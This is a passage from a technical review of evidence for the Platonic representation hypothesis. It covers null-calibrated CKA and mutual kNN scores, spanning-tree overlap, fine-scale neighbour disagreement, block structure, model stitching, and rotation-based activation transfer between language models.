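where P is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. It is 100 if a layer varies equally in 100 directions and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. They compared the BLOOMZ and LLaMA language models with vision models. The highest chance level of any layer pair averaged between about 0.13 and 0.22, depending on the language model. This is far below 0.80, but still a large part of BLOOMZ's average raw scores, which ran from 0.34 for the smallest model to 0.38 for the largest.

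Chance similarity may also account for some of the high CKA that earlier work found between untrained language models, but it cannot explain why those models shared so many nearest neighbours.

### Picking the best of many layer pairs

Huh and colleagues kept only the highest score among all the pairs of layers. The highest of many scores tends to be high even if all of them are due to luck. For unrelated models with M layer pairs, the expected maximum is at most

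μ + Cσ√(log M),

where μ is the chance level of a single pair, σ describes how much the scores vary, and C is a constant. This limit grows slowly. Going from 2 layers per model to 128 raises M from 4 to 16,384, but √(log M) only from 1.2 to 3.1. In simulations with unrelated representations, Gröger and colleagues nevertheless found that the best CKA was consistently higher with 128 layers than with 2. Deeper models are usually wider too, so both effects raise the scores of larger models.

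### Null calibration

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure how high the same procedure scores when the inputs do not correspond. For a vision model and a language model, the steps are:

1. Score every pair of layers on the matched images and captions, and keep the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. Using the same shuffle for every layer, score all the layer pairs again and keep the highest score.
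3. Repeat step 2 with new shuffles, for example 500 times.
4. Sort the 501 scores, including the original one, and take the 476th as the threshold τ. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
5. Compute the calibrated score:

T_cal = max( (T − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. For the partly related models described above, with one layer each, τ is about 0.80. The raw score of 0.85 therefore becomes 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, the same score that unlimited inputs would have given.

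Step 2 repeats the whole search over layers, so the threshold also accounts for the number of layers. In the simulations, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflated the scores of deeper models. The method needs no formula for the chance level and works with any similarity measure, but it assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from each video, the shuffling has to take the groups into account.

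### The 204 vision-language pairs

Gröger and colleagues applied null calibration to Huh and colleagues' image-caption experiment, using 17 vision models and 12 language models. For each similarity measure, they correlated the scores with the language models' ranking by ability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA (corrected for self-comparisons) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
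| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures cover only 48 of the 204 pairs, those with DINOv2 vision models, because calibrating this measure takes a lot of computation. A similar experiment with videos and captions also showed no trend under CKA. Mutual kNN rose with language ability in that experiment, but the rise was clear only for the two largest video models.

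Calibration removed much of the growth in CKA with model size, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance under both CKA and mutual kNN. The pairs involve only 12 language models from three families, so the remaining correlation of 0.45 could reflect either a weaker trend with size or differences between the families.

The raw correlation of 0.86 can be consistent with the report by Huh and colleagues that the trend under CKA was very weak. A correlation measures how steadily a score rises, not how far, so a small, steady rise would produce both results.

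Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how close neighbours are. They used a version of CKA that replaces inner products with

exp(−distance² / 2σ²),

which falls quickly towards zero as the distance grows. With σ = 0.1, the calibrated scores were close to zero, and most pairs did not differ reliably from chance. They concluded that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. This test may have been too insensitive to support that conclusion. The vectors all have length 1, and at σ = 0.1 two inputs only 0.5 apart already get a similarity of about 0.000004. Almost every input then resembles only itself, so any two models have nearly the same table. With σ = 0.5 or more, the similarity was above chance again, though it did not grow steadily with model size.

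These results led Gröger and colleagues to propose the Aristotelian hypothesis of shared neighbourhoods, which they say refines rather than refutes the Platonic hypothesis. Two models with the same full geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one. But Huh and colleagues had argued mathematically that ideal models will share the whole table of similarities, and the Aristotelian hypothesis drops this important prediction.

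### Do spanning trees show global convergence?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing mutual kNN with CKA changes two things at once. Mutual kNN is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. A fairer comparison needs a global measure that also ignores exact distances.

A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the points. To build it, one goes through the pairs of points from closest to farthest and links each pair not yet connected. A tree on N points has N − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that two models' trees have in common.

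For example, model A placed the six items from the section on measures along a line in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and model B placed them in the order 1, 2, 5, 6, 3, 4. In both models the items formed three close pairs.

| | Links within pairs | Links between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tree in A | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 2–3, 4–5 |
| Tree in B | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 2–5, 6–3 |

The trees share three of their five links, so the overlap is 0.6, while mutual kNN with k = 1 is 1.

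You and colleagues applied this measure to the same 204 pairs, with null calibration. All pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size, as mutual kNN did. They concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

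weight = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / t),

where d_A and d_B are the distances in the two models, on a common scale, and t sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 with t = 1, 0.39 with t = 0.1 and almost zero with t = 0.01. At these three settings, calibrated mutual kNN kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value on average, and tree overlap kept 83%, 35% and 6%.

A stricter criterion lowers any such score, so the more important result is that the growth with model size also weakened as the tolerance shrank. But these figures suggest that the shared links typically differ in length by only about 10%, so the models' distances may match roughly, though not exactly. Even a rough match may not mean much, since distances between points in a high-dimensional space tend to be similar anyway.

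The case for global convergence depends on which links the models share. Shi and colleagues prove that, if no two distances are equal, a spanning tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, because no shorter link could connect that point to the rest. Only the remaining links, which they call bridges, contain information beyond nearest neighbours. In the six-item example, the models share all the nearest-neighbour links but neither bridge.

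For 136 pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures nearest-neighbour agreement, which probably explains why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between tree overlap and mutual kNN. The 88% figure does not show that bridges agree unusually badly, because it is close to the 84 to 85% expected if the shared links were a random sample of a language model's tree.

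The bridges agreed more than expected by chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layer and in all pairs at the last layer. The overlap was small, with medians of 1.6% and 3.5%, compared with 0.1% by chance. It is unclear whether the overlap grows with model size. Among the BLOOMZ models, the trend was slightly negative at the middle layer (−0.16) and positive at the last one (0.57), but neither was statistically significant. You et al. note that individual links in a tree need not be long and that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

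### How calibration can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues also question whether the CKA trend disappears. They calculated the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size within each of four model families, and averaged it over the 17 vision models. A value of 1 means that CKA rose with every increase in size.

| Family | Number of models | Size (billions of weights) | Trend in raw CKA | After calibration |
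|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

These differences arise because the calibration threshold for a maximum over layers lies close to the highest chance level of any layer pair, while the best match between the two models may come from a different pair. In most BLOOMZ models, the highest chance level was in the first two layers, whereas the best match was usually in the last tenth of the network. From the smallest model to the largest, the average raw score and the threshold both rose by about 0.05, so the trend disappeared after calibration. But the chance level of the best-matching layers hardly changed. When Shi and colleagues searched only the second half of each language model and subtracted the average chance score, the trend was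 0.89 again. For BLOOMZ, the calibration seems to hide real growth in the later layers.

This explanation fits LLaMA-1 less well. There the highest chance level and the best match were at similar depths, and the threshold rose by 0.033 while the raw score rose by only 0.014. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, to −0.88, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. Chance similarity may well account for the rise in LLaMA-1's raw scores, as Gröger and colleagues would expect.

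In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size and the threshold by only 0.006, so similarity still grew with size after calibration. Shi and colleagues had predicted a clear drop before running this test, but their account of the threshold still held up well. They used the raw scores and chance levels calculated separately for each model to predict which of two Pythia models would score higher after calibration. They made a prediction for 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 were correct.

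Mutual kNN does not have this problem because its chance level is the same for every layer pair. Calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 in any family.

### What remains undecided about global convergence

The evidence that models share some of their overall geometry is fairly strong. Besides the CKA scores above chance, Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Schnaus and others that matches images to captions without any known pairs, by rotating one model's points onto the other's. On average, it ranked 15% of the candidates ahead of the correct match, compared with about half for random guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, which learned from matched pairs. The shared geometry is therefore enough for only a rough match.

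The evidence that this similarity grows with model size is less consistent. Choosing the layers in advance avoids the dispute over thresholds. When Shi and colleagues did this at the middle and last layers, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families. The dispute can also be avoided with unbiased CKA, whose average chance level is zero for every layer pair. Calibration hardly changed its trend in the four families, but Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced the trend from 0.65 to −0.01. It is not clear whether the results differ because Gröger and colleagues ranked models from three families together, while Shi and colleagues looked within each family.

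How researchers prepare the data can matter even more than calibration. The later studies kept the cap that Huh and colleagues put on unusually large activations. After subtracting chance agreement at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, Shi and colleagues found trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual kNN with the cap, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. So even the growth in shared neighbours, which all the studies accept, can depend on how researchers treat a few extreme values. The studies also measured this growth on about a thousand inputs, and models are less likely to share neighbours in larger sets.

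The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends cannot be statistically significant on their own, because each family has only three sizes, and similarity would rise with each increase in size one time in six by chance. Width, depth and ability also increase together in these families, so their effects are hard to separate. Pythia, with seven sizes, gives the clearest evidence so far that global similarity can grow by more than chance, but its largest model in this test had only 6.9 billion weights.

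## Do models disagree on fine distinctions, and does size make it worse?

In a set of just a thousand inputs, an image's ten nearest neighbours may not resemble it much, and two models may agree on them only because the set contains nothing closer. Sophia Koepke, Alexei Efros and two colleagues tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by using a much larger set.

### From a thousand candidates to 15 million

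Koepke and colleagues used the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as the Platonic experiment for their queries, but searched for each query's neighbours in larger collections, first a million Wikipedia items and then 15 million images and captions from the web. They used DINOv2 as the vision model and OpenLLaMA, which has 3 billion weights, as the language model.

| Candidates | Mutual kNN, k = 1 | Mutual kNN, k = 10 | Chance, k = 10 |
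|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.01 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

One query shows the rear of a 2004 Volvo S80. Among 1,024 captions, the language model's nearest neighbour was a caption about a 1995 Holden station wagon. Among a million, it was a caption for the front of the same type of Volvo. A vision model might instead choose a different car photographed from behind, which would count as a mismatch even though both choices are sensible.

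When the researchers compared two vision models or two language models, the score stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so searching a larger set does not automatically lower it. For k = 1 on up to a million items, an earlier version of the paper gives ranges of 0.59 to 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and 0.35 to 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. Two sizes from one family are an easy comparison, but the later version also reports stable agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP.

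The image-text score still fell when the team reselected the best layers for each set size, used other models, or replaced the captions with descriptions of about 500 words. It also fell when they compared language models with video or audio models, using up to 100,000 items.

The score stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the items as the set grew. Among a million items, better language models agreed more with DINOv2 when k was 10,000, but not when k was 10. The original trend is therefore in agreement about which 1% of the items are nearest to a query. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share only coarse structure.

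However, even coarse agreement can narrow the candidates to a small fraction of the dataset. Suppose that two models narrow the candidates to the same pool and then each pick ten of them at random. A score of 0.135 would correspond to a pool of 74 items out of 1,024, and a score of 0.008 to a pool of 1,250 out of 15 million, or one item in 12,000. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so better-than-chance agreement does not establish convergence. The pool estimate also overstates the models' agreement, because most of the exact matches in the largest sets were near-duplicates that the team had failed to remove.

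### A larger set tests a finer scale

Shi and colleagues argue that the score falls at least partly because it no longer measures the same thing. With k fixed, adding candidates brings the tenth neighbour closer to the query, so the models have to agree on smaller differences in distance.

Two models can share a smaller fraction of their nearest neighbours when more items are compared, even if the models differ by the same amount. Suppose model A spaces its items evenly along a line of length 1, and model B uses the same positions but moves each item by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction. With 100 items, the ten nearest neighbours extend 0.05 to each side, so the shifts matter only near the edge of the neighbourhood, and the models share about 93% of their neighbours. With 10,000 items, the ten nearest neighbours extend only 0.0005 to each side. Model B's neighbours then come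 from about 200 items that the shifts have shuffled, so the overlap drops to about 5%. If we compare the 1,000 nearest neighbours instead of ten, the overlap returns to about 93%.

Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this. The number of neighbours that change between two models depends on how many items cross the boundary of the neighbourhood, and that boundary moves inward as items are added. They also measured how quickly the overlap falls, using between 256 and 16,384 captioned photographs. If the overlap is proportional to the number of items raised to some power, that power describes the rate of decline.

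| Models compared | Power (median) | Change when the set doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia language models with different seeds | −0.01 | −1% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | −33% |
| Unrelated models | −1.00 | −50% |

The median overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 for the vision-language pairs. Scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4% when each k was the same fraction of its set.

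This explains why the two settings gave different answers, but the disagreement that Koepke and colleagues found remains. The set grew equally for every kind of pair, yet agreement between vision and language models fell much faster than agreement between two vision models. Vision and language models therefore do arrange the same items differently at fine scales. Koepke and colleagues also say that a fixed k becomes a finer test as the set grows, so the two teams differ mainly in emphasis. The models themselves stayed the same, so the fall in agreement does not show that any of them became less alike.

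### Newer language models

Huh and colleagues expected vision and language models to become more alike as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues checked this on the original 1,024 items with 55 language models. They fitted a straight line relating benchmark scores to agreement with DINOv2 for 19 models from the original study, then used it to predict the agreement of 36 newer ones. They judged the predictions by

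R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²,

where a is a newer model's agreement with DINOv2, â is the prediction and ā is the average for the newer models. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means that the line predicts worse than the average would.

| Benchmark | Original models, mutual kNN | Newer models, mutual kNN | Newer models, RSA | Newer models, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
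| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

The RSA and CKA results use null calibration. Under mutual kNN, the old trend partly continues on the two benchmarks closest to language models' training data, but not on the four that test reasoning and knowledge. Excluding models further trained to follow instructions or reason did not restore the trend.

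A negative R² alone does not show that agreement has stopped rising. For example, if three newer models score 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17 and the line predicts 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19, R² is −5, although agreement rises as steeply as predicted. Better evidence for a plateau is that smoothed curves of RSA and CKA flatten across the newer models on every benchmark.

The plateau could have causes other than the language models. The vision models in this test did not improve along with the language models, although the result was similar for all four sizes of DINOv2. The test also used Wikipedia's short captions, and the same researchers found that longer captions raise agreement. The short captions may contain too little information about the images for better language models to raise agreement further.

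### Coarse and fine structure on ImageNet

Koepke and colleagues studied what vision and language models share by giving the vision models ImageNet photographs and the language models detailed descriptions of them, written by Google's Gemini. They used the agreement between two good vision models as a ceiling. Under RSA, this agreement was about 0.95 for models from the same family and 0.82 for DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3.

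| Measure | Vision-language agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all images | 51–58% |
| RSA, images within one class | 77–85% |
| RSA, class averages | 84% of the lowest-scoring vision pair |

Longer descriptions raised agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information, not from missing detail. This is plausible, because language models that read the same descriptions agreed closely with one another. But a long description can leave out visual details that affect how far apart a vision model places images, so missing information may explain part of the gap.

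The difference between CKA and RSA comes from how they weight directions. RSA agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 when only each model's top three principal components were kept, and fell to 0.55 when all were included. Those three components held 27% and 31% of the two models' variance but carried 80% of the weight in CKA. Eleven other language models gave nearly the same result.

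The minor components are not just noise, since models of the same modality share their structure. Including these components lowered agreement between two vision models by at most 0.02 and between two language models by only 0.003. Vision and language models largely do not share this structure with each other. Koepke and colleagues also point out that each model's truncated distances get closer to its full distances as components are added, but this is weaker evidence because it would happen even if the added components were noise.

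The results do not fully support the paper's summary that the gap is largest for the finest distinctions. Relative to the ceiling, agreement within classes was much higher than agreement across all images. With many classes, almost all pairs of images come from different classes, so the lowest figure mainly reflects disagreement about distances between images of different things, such as a particular dog and a particular boat. Averaging the images in each class removes much of this disagreement.

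A test in the earlier version also suggests that the models share some structure within classes. For each of 1,000 query images, the test used 49 candidates from every class. DINOv2's nearest neighbour was from the right class 46.1% of the time and OpenLLaMA's 58.0%, and the two models chose the same image about 11% of the time. The paper treats this as a sign that their representations are organised differently, but 11% is more than agreement on categories alone can explain. If the models always agreed on the class and then chose one of its 49 images at random, they would match only about 2% of the time. Near-duplicate photographs may account for some of the matches.

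### Do larger networks become less alike?

Models diverge if larger ones are less alike than smaller ones, and they fail to converge if their similarity stays flat as they grow. Two results are failures to converge in this sense: similarity plateaued among newer language models, and it showed no trend at k = 10 on a million items, where every language model had a low score.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained image networks of many widths and depths on small photographs, with ten seeds for each, and compared all the layers using CKA. In small networks, a layer resembled its counterpart in another run almost as much as it resembled itself. The largest networks each contained a long block of layers that were nearly identical to one another but very different from the block in any other run. Layers outside the block were still somewhat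 similar between runs.

Whether the block appeared depended on a network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same networks on fewer images, the block appeared in narrower ones too. The block also seemed to contribute little to the network's performance. A linear classifier's accuracy barely improved from one layer of the block to the next, and removing some of these layers hardly affected the network's accuracy.

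A follow-up paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), traced the block to a small group of images that produced huge activations. In one run these images had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same network, white ones. A plain blue picture activated the first network even more strongly, but a plain white one did not.

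A few such images can dominate CKA. When one direction holds nearly all the variance in both networks, CKA is approximately

(u_A · u_B)²,

where u_A and u_B list the images' positions along that direction in each network, centred and scaled to length 1. Suppose that one tenth of the images have large values in network A and a different tenth have large values in network B, while all other values are equal. The product u_A · u_B is then −0.1/0.9, or about −0.11, and CKA is only 0.01. The networks could treat all the remaining variation identically without raising this score much.

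The block disappeared in all three runs examined when researchers left out the 10% of images with the largest values. Random colour changes during training also weakened it. Starting from a pretrained network, or using a method that randomly mixes a network's branches, weakened the block and made different runs more alike. The large networks diverged in these layers under CKA because of a particular way of training them, so the divergence was not an inevitable result of size. Extreme activations may also matter in language models, since the BLOOMZ size trends reversed when researchers stopped capping them.

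Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found the opposite effect of width. They compared ten image networks at each of several widths. Wider networks were more alike, with CKA approaching 1, and early layers reached high similarity at smaller widths than later ones. Chance agreement, which can raise CKA in wide layers, is unlikely to explain scores this high, because two unrelated layers that each vary equally in 100 directions would score only about 0.01 on 10,000 test images.

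The two findings may apply to different ranges of size. Width could make runs more alike until a network becomes very large for its training set, and then a few images start to dominate. Neither study tested this explanation directly. Runs with high CKA can also still differ in fine details. In the layer before the output, Kornblith and colleagues found that two runs shared only about ten of 64 dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

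### Seeds and sizes of language models

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared nine training runs of Pythia with different random seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that each compute separately how much to use every earlier token. At 16 points in training, Trott measured the average share of attention each head placed on the token immediately before the current one, and recorded the highest. This produced one curve per run, and Trott correlated the curves of different runs.

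Curves from same-size models trained with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Among runs of different sizes, correlations were higher for larger models, which fits with convergence. Timing was more consistent than location, because the heads that attended most to the previous token were often in different layers in different runs.

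Trott also placed all the runs on a two-dimensional map, with similar curves close together. For each size, Trott divided the average distance to the centres of the other sizes by the average distance of that size's seeds from their own centre.

| Pythia model | Distance to other sizes ÷ spread of its own seeds |
|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 11.4 |
| 70 million | 3.37 |
| 160 million | 2.42 |
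| 410 million | 4.0 |

The 14-million-weight seeds formed a tight group far from the rest. Trott attributes the lower ratios of larger models both to a wider spread among seeds and to smaller distances between sizes. A wider spread would suggest divergence, while smaller distances would suggest convergence, and how much each contributes cannot be determined from the ratio alone. The ratio also rises again at the largest size. Since the curves describe only one simple behaviour during training, they are weak evidence about whether whole representations converge or diverge.

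Other comparisons within one modality give little support to a general divergence. Late in training, the predictions of Pythia models with different seeds converged faster when the models were larger. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of vision models from the same family shared the most neighbours, while pairs that included small models or crossed families shared the fewest. With one ImageNet photograph per class, so that a photograph's neighbours had to come from other classes, the scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.68. With 20 per class, most neighbours came from the same class and the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. The larger vision models therefore agreed more on the harder comparison, the one with a single photograph per class, although six pairs are too few to separate the effect of size from that of family.

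The evidence from individual features is harder to classify. Larger Pythia models have more matching neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. Larger dictionaries of features also overlap less, even when they describe the same model.

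## Can one model use another model's representations?

Comparing two models' neighbours, features or errors does not show whether one model could work with the other's activations. As the animal example showed, models with identical representations can use them differently, and models with a low similarity score may need only a simple stretch to use each other's representations.

Researchers can test this by putting one model's activations into another. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of a second. Activation swapping keeps all of the receiving model's layers but replaces some of its activations with translated activations from another model.

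### Stitching

Suppose f is the front part of one network, the sender, and g is the back part of another, the receiver. The stitched network computes g(T(f(x))), where T is a simple map, usually linear, between the two layers. Researchers freeze f and g and train only T. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) scores the two layers by how well the stitched network performs relative to the receiver on its own. Task loss matching, the usual way to train T, optimizes it for correct final answers. Direct matching instead trains T to bring T(f(x)) as close as possible to the receiver's own activations at that layer.

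Stitching is more likely to work when the two models' representations have similar geometry. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), which traces the idea of stitching to Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015, bounds the stitched network's error in terms of kernel alignment, the quantity that CKA measures after centring. It is much less safe to infer similar geometry from successful stitching.

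Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to name handwritten digits whatever their background colour, and another to name the colour whatever the digit. They then stitched the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network, using images in which each digit always had its own colour. The stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone. To rule out leaked information about shape, they repeated the test with plain patches of colour and a receiving network trained on grey digits. The stitched network classified every patch correctly.

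They also tried larger networks. The table gives the accuracy of the stitched network for three of the six places where they joined the halves. The last column shows the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it shows the receiver's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the last layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
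| Ordinary ImageNet → stylised ImageNet | 58.4% | 61.5% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised ImageNet → ordinary ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes → ten birdsongs | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clusters of random vectors → ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |

The last row has no sender network. Smith and colleagues drew a random vector for each class, added noise to make many examples, and trained T to pass these examples to an ImageNet classifier.

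The researchers suggest that stitching succeeds largely because the representations form well-separated clusters. Linear algebra shows why that can be enough. Suppose the sender's representations of ten classes lie near the points c₁ to c₁₀, and none of these points is a weighted sum of the others. For any ten target points t₁ to t₁₀, there is then a matrix T with Tcₖ = tₖ for every k. T can therefore map "red" to the point that the receiver classifies as "zero", although red and zero have nothing in common. Consistent with this, stitching accuracy fell when the researchers made each random cluster more diffuse. They could even stitch a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, at least in the later layers.

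A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because a suitable linear map may exist even if training didn't find it. The stylised network performs worse on its own task, which may explain the failure in the second row.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender represents it almost exactly as it represents the image. They train T on these altered inputs, with the receiver's response to each input as the target, and then test the stitched network on ordinary images. If the sender detects only colour, the altered input will have the right colour but no recognisable digit. A receiver that recognises digits will respond unpredictably, so T cannot learn to turn red into zero. The test distinguished networks that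 relied on different cues, and showed that adversarially trained and ordinary networks were less alike than earlier stitching experiments had suggested.

### Plato's Key

A rotation is a much more restricted map than the ones used in stitching, because it cannot rearrange clusters arbitrarily. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rotation lets one language model use another's representation to recall a fact. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", a recipient model answers "Berlin". The team took a donor model's hidden state (its activations at one layer and one token) at the word "France", applied the rotation, and substituted the result for the recipient's state at "Germany". The swap succeeded if the recipient then answered "Paris".

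Earlier work suggests that a model's early and middle layers build a kind of key at the last token of the subject, and that later layers use this key to look up the answer. The swap replaces the key and leaves the lookup to the recipient. The translation is

ẑ = μ_B + s R (z − μ_A),

where z is the donor's state, and μ_A and μ_B are the average states of the donor and recipient. R is the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best aligns the two models' centred states, as in the Procrustes distance. The single number s matches their overall spread. Cheng and colleagues calculated R and s directly from fewer than 5,000 facts, without any gradual training.

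The researchers tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models, which came from eight families and had 1.5 to 27 billion weights. The 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and each test used only facts that both models could recall. They chose the layers using a separate set of facts and tested the map on subjects they had not used to fit it.

| State put into the recipient | Median success | Range over pairs |
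|---|---|---|
| Its own state for the other subject | 55% | 44–65% |
| The donor's state, rotated and scaled | 41% | 34–46% |
| Best control, such as a random rotation | at most 2.2% | 0.6–2.2% |

The 41% should be compared with 55%, since swapping a single state often fails even without translation. Depending on the pair, the donor's state worked about 60% to 93% as often as the recipient's own. The highest ratio was for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are related and so not independent. In nine of the 20 pairs, both models came from the same family. The median success rate for the other 11 pairs was still 40%, so shared ancestry does not explain the result, although ten of those 11 involved Llama-3.1-8B.

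More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. Ridge regression, which can also stretch and shear, beat it in one pair and lost in 11. Rescaling the regression's output changed this to four wins and three losses. Since regression tends to shrink uncertain predictions towards the average and rescaling helped, the length of the state probably matters to the recipient's later layers.

Two further results suggest a structure common to all the models. Rotating from model A to B and then from B to C kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. A rotation restricted to 256 principal components in each model kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. Donor states also recovered 18% of "dark memories", facts that a recipient apparently stores but fails to recall. Cheng and colleagues infer that recall can fail because the key is poor, not because the knowledge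 is missing. This inference holds only if the donor's state carries just the key and not the answer.

The experiment is strong evidence that language models share a usable representation of the subjects of facts. It covers single-step recall of facts that both models have learned, so it provides little evidence about how models reason or plan. Trask (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, that "neural networks are converging on the same neurons". But a rotation mixes each neuron with all the others, so the transfer does not require individual neurons to match. Most neurons in the Pythia models compared earlier also had no counterpart.

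### Other successful transfers

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found similar transfer between small models that had each learned a single language. They fitted a rotation for each layer on translated sentence pairs and used it unchanged to move a country's representation from an English model into a German one. This made that country's capital a more likely answer in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when they used the German model's own states and about 50% when they used random ones. The rotation therefore achieved roughly 73% of the gain over chance that the German model's own states did. Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the prediction, but they counted any increase in the answer's probability.

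This test is stricter than the one in *Plato's Key* in one respect, because the team fitted the rotation on different material from the facts it transferred. The two models also had almost no training text in common. Transfer from English to four other languages succeeded in at least 66% of cases. Five larger models from different research groups, each trained on one language, had an average CKA of 0.71 for matching sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones, so chance accounts for only part of the similarity.

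A rotation can also connect images and text. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) studies networks that learn by predicting the representation of one observation from that of another. It proves that such networks, trained separately on different modalities, learn the same representation up to a rotation if each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene. In practice, separately trained image and text encoders were combined into a working caption writer using one rotation. The representations of a text network of this kind with 109 million weights matched those of image encoders better than any tested language model's did, even though the largest had 72 billion weights. This supports a form of convergence that depends on the training objective, since next-word prediction pairs parts of one document rather than two observations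 of the same scene.

Transferred activations can preserve a model's average performance and still change its predictions. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary of features for four language models, which allows activations encoded from one model to be decoded into another. Decoding into a different model lowered the recovered prediction quality by only about 0.015 compared with decoding into the same model, on a scale where 1 is no loss. But the divergence from the receiving model's normal predictions roughly doubled, from 0.27–0.32 to 0.45–0.65.

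### Failed transfers

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to transfer intermediate steps of reasoning from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. They used 396 questions that require combining several facts, and translated the smaller model's states into the larger model's with a linear map. The translated states had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own states. But when they substituted the translated states at one layer of the larger model, the share of outputs containing the right answer fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. Correcting the length of the vectors raised it only to 0.8%. Reinserting the larger model's own states left it at 8.8%, so the procedure itself did not cause the drop.

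A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error of nearly a quarter of the vector's length. If all the states point in roughly the same direction, as they often do in language models, an error this large could obscure most of the differences between them. *Plato's Key* subtracted the average state before fitting its rotation and replaced only one state per prompt, while Zhang and Xin replaced all of a layer's states for the prompt. The larger Pythia model could also barely do the task to begin with, so the failure may not extend to stronger models.

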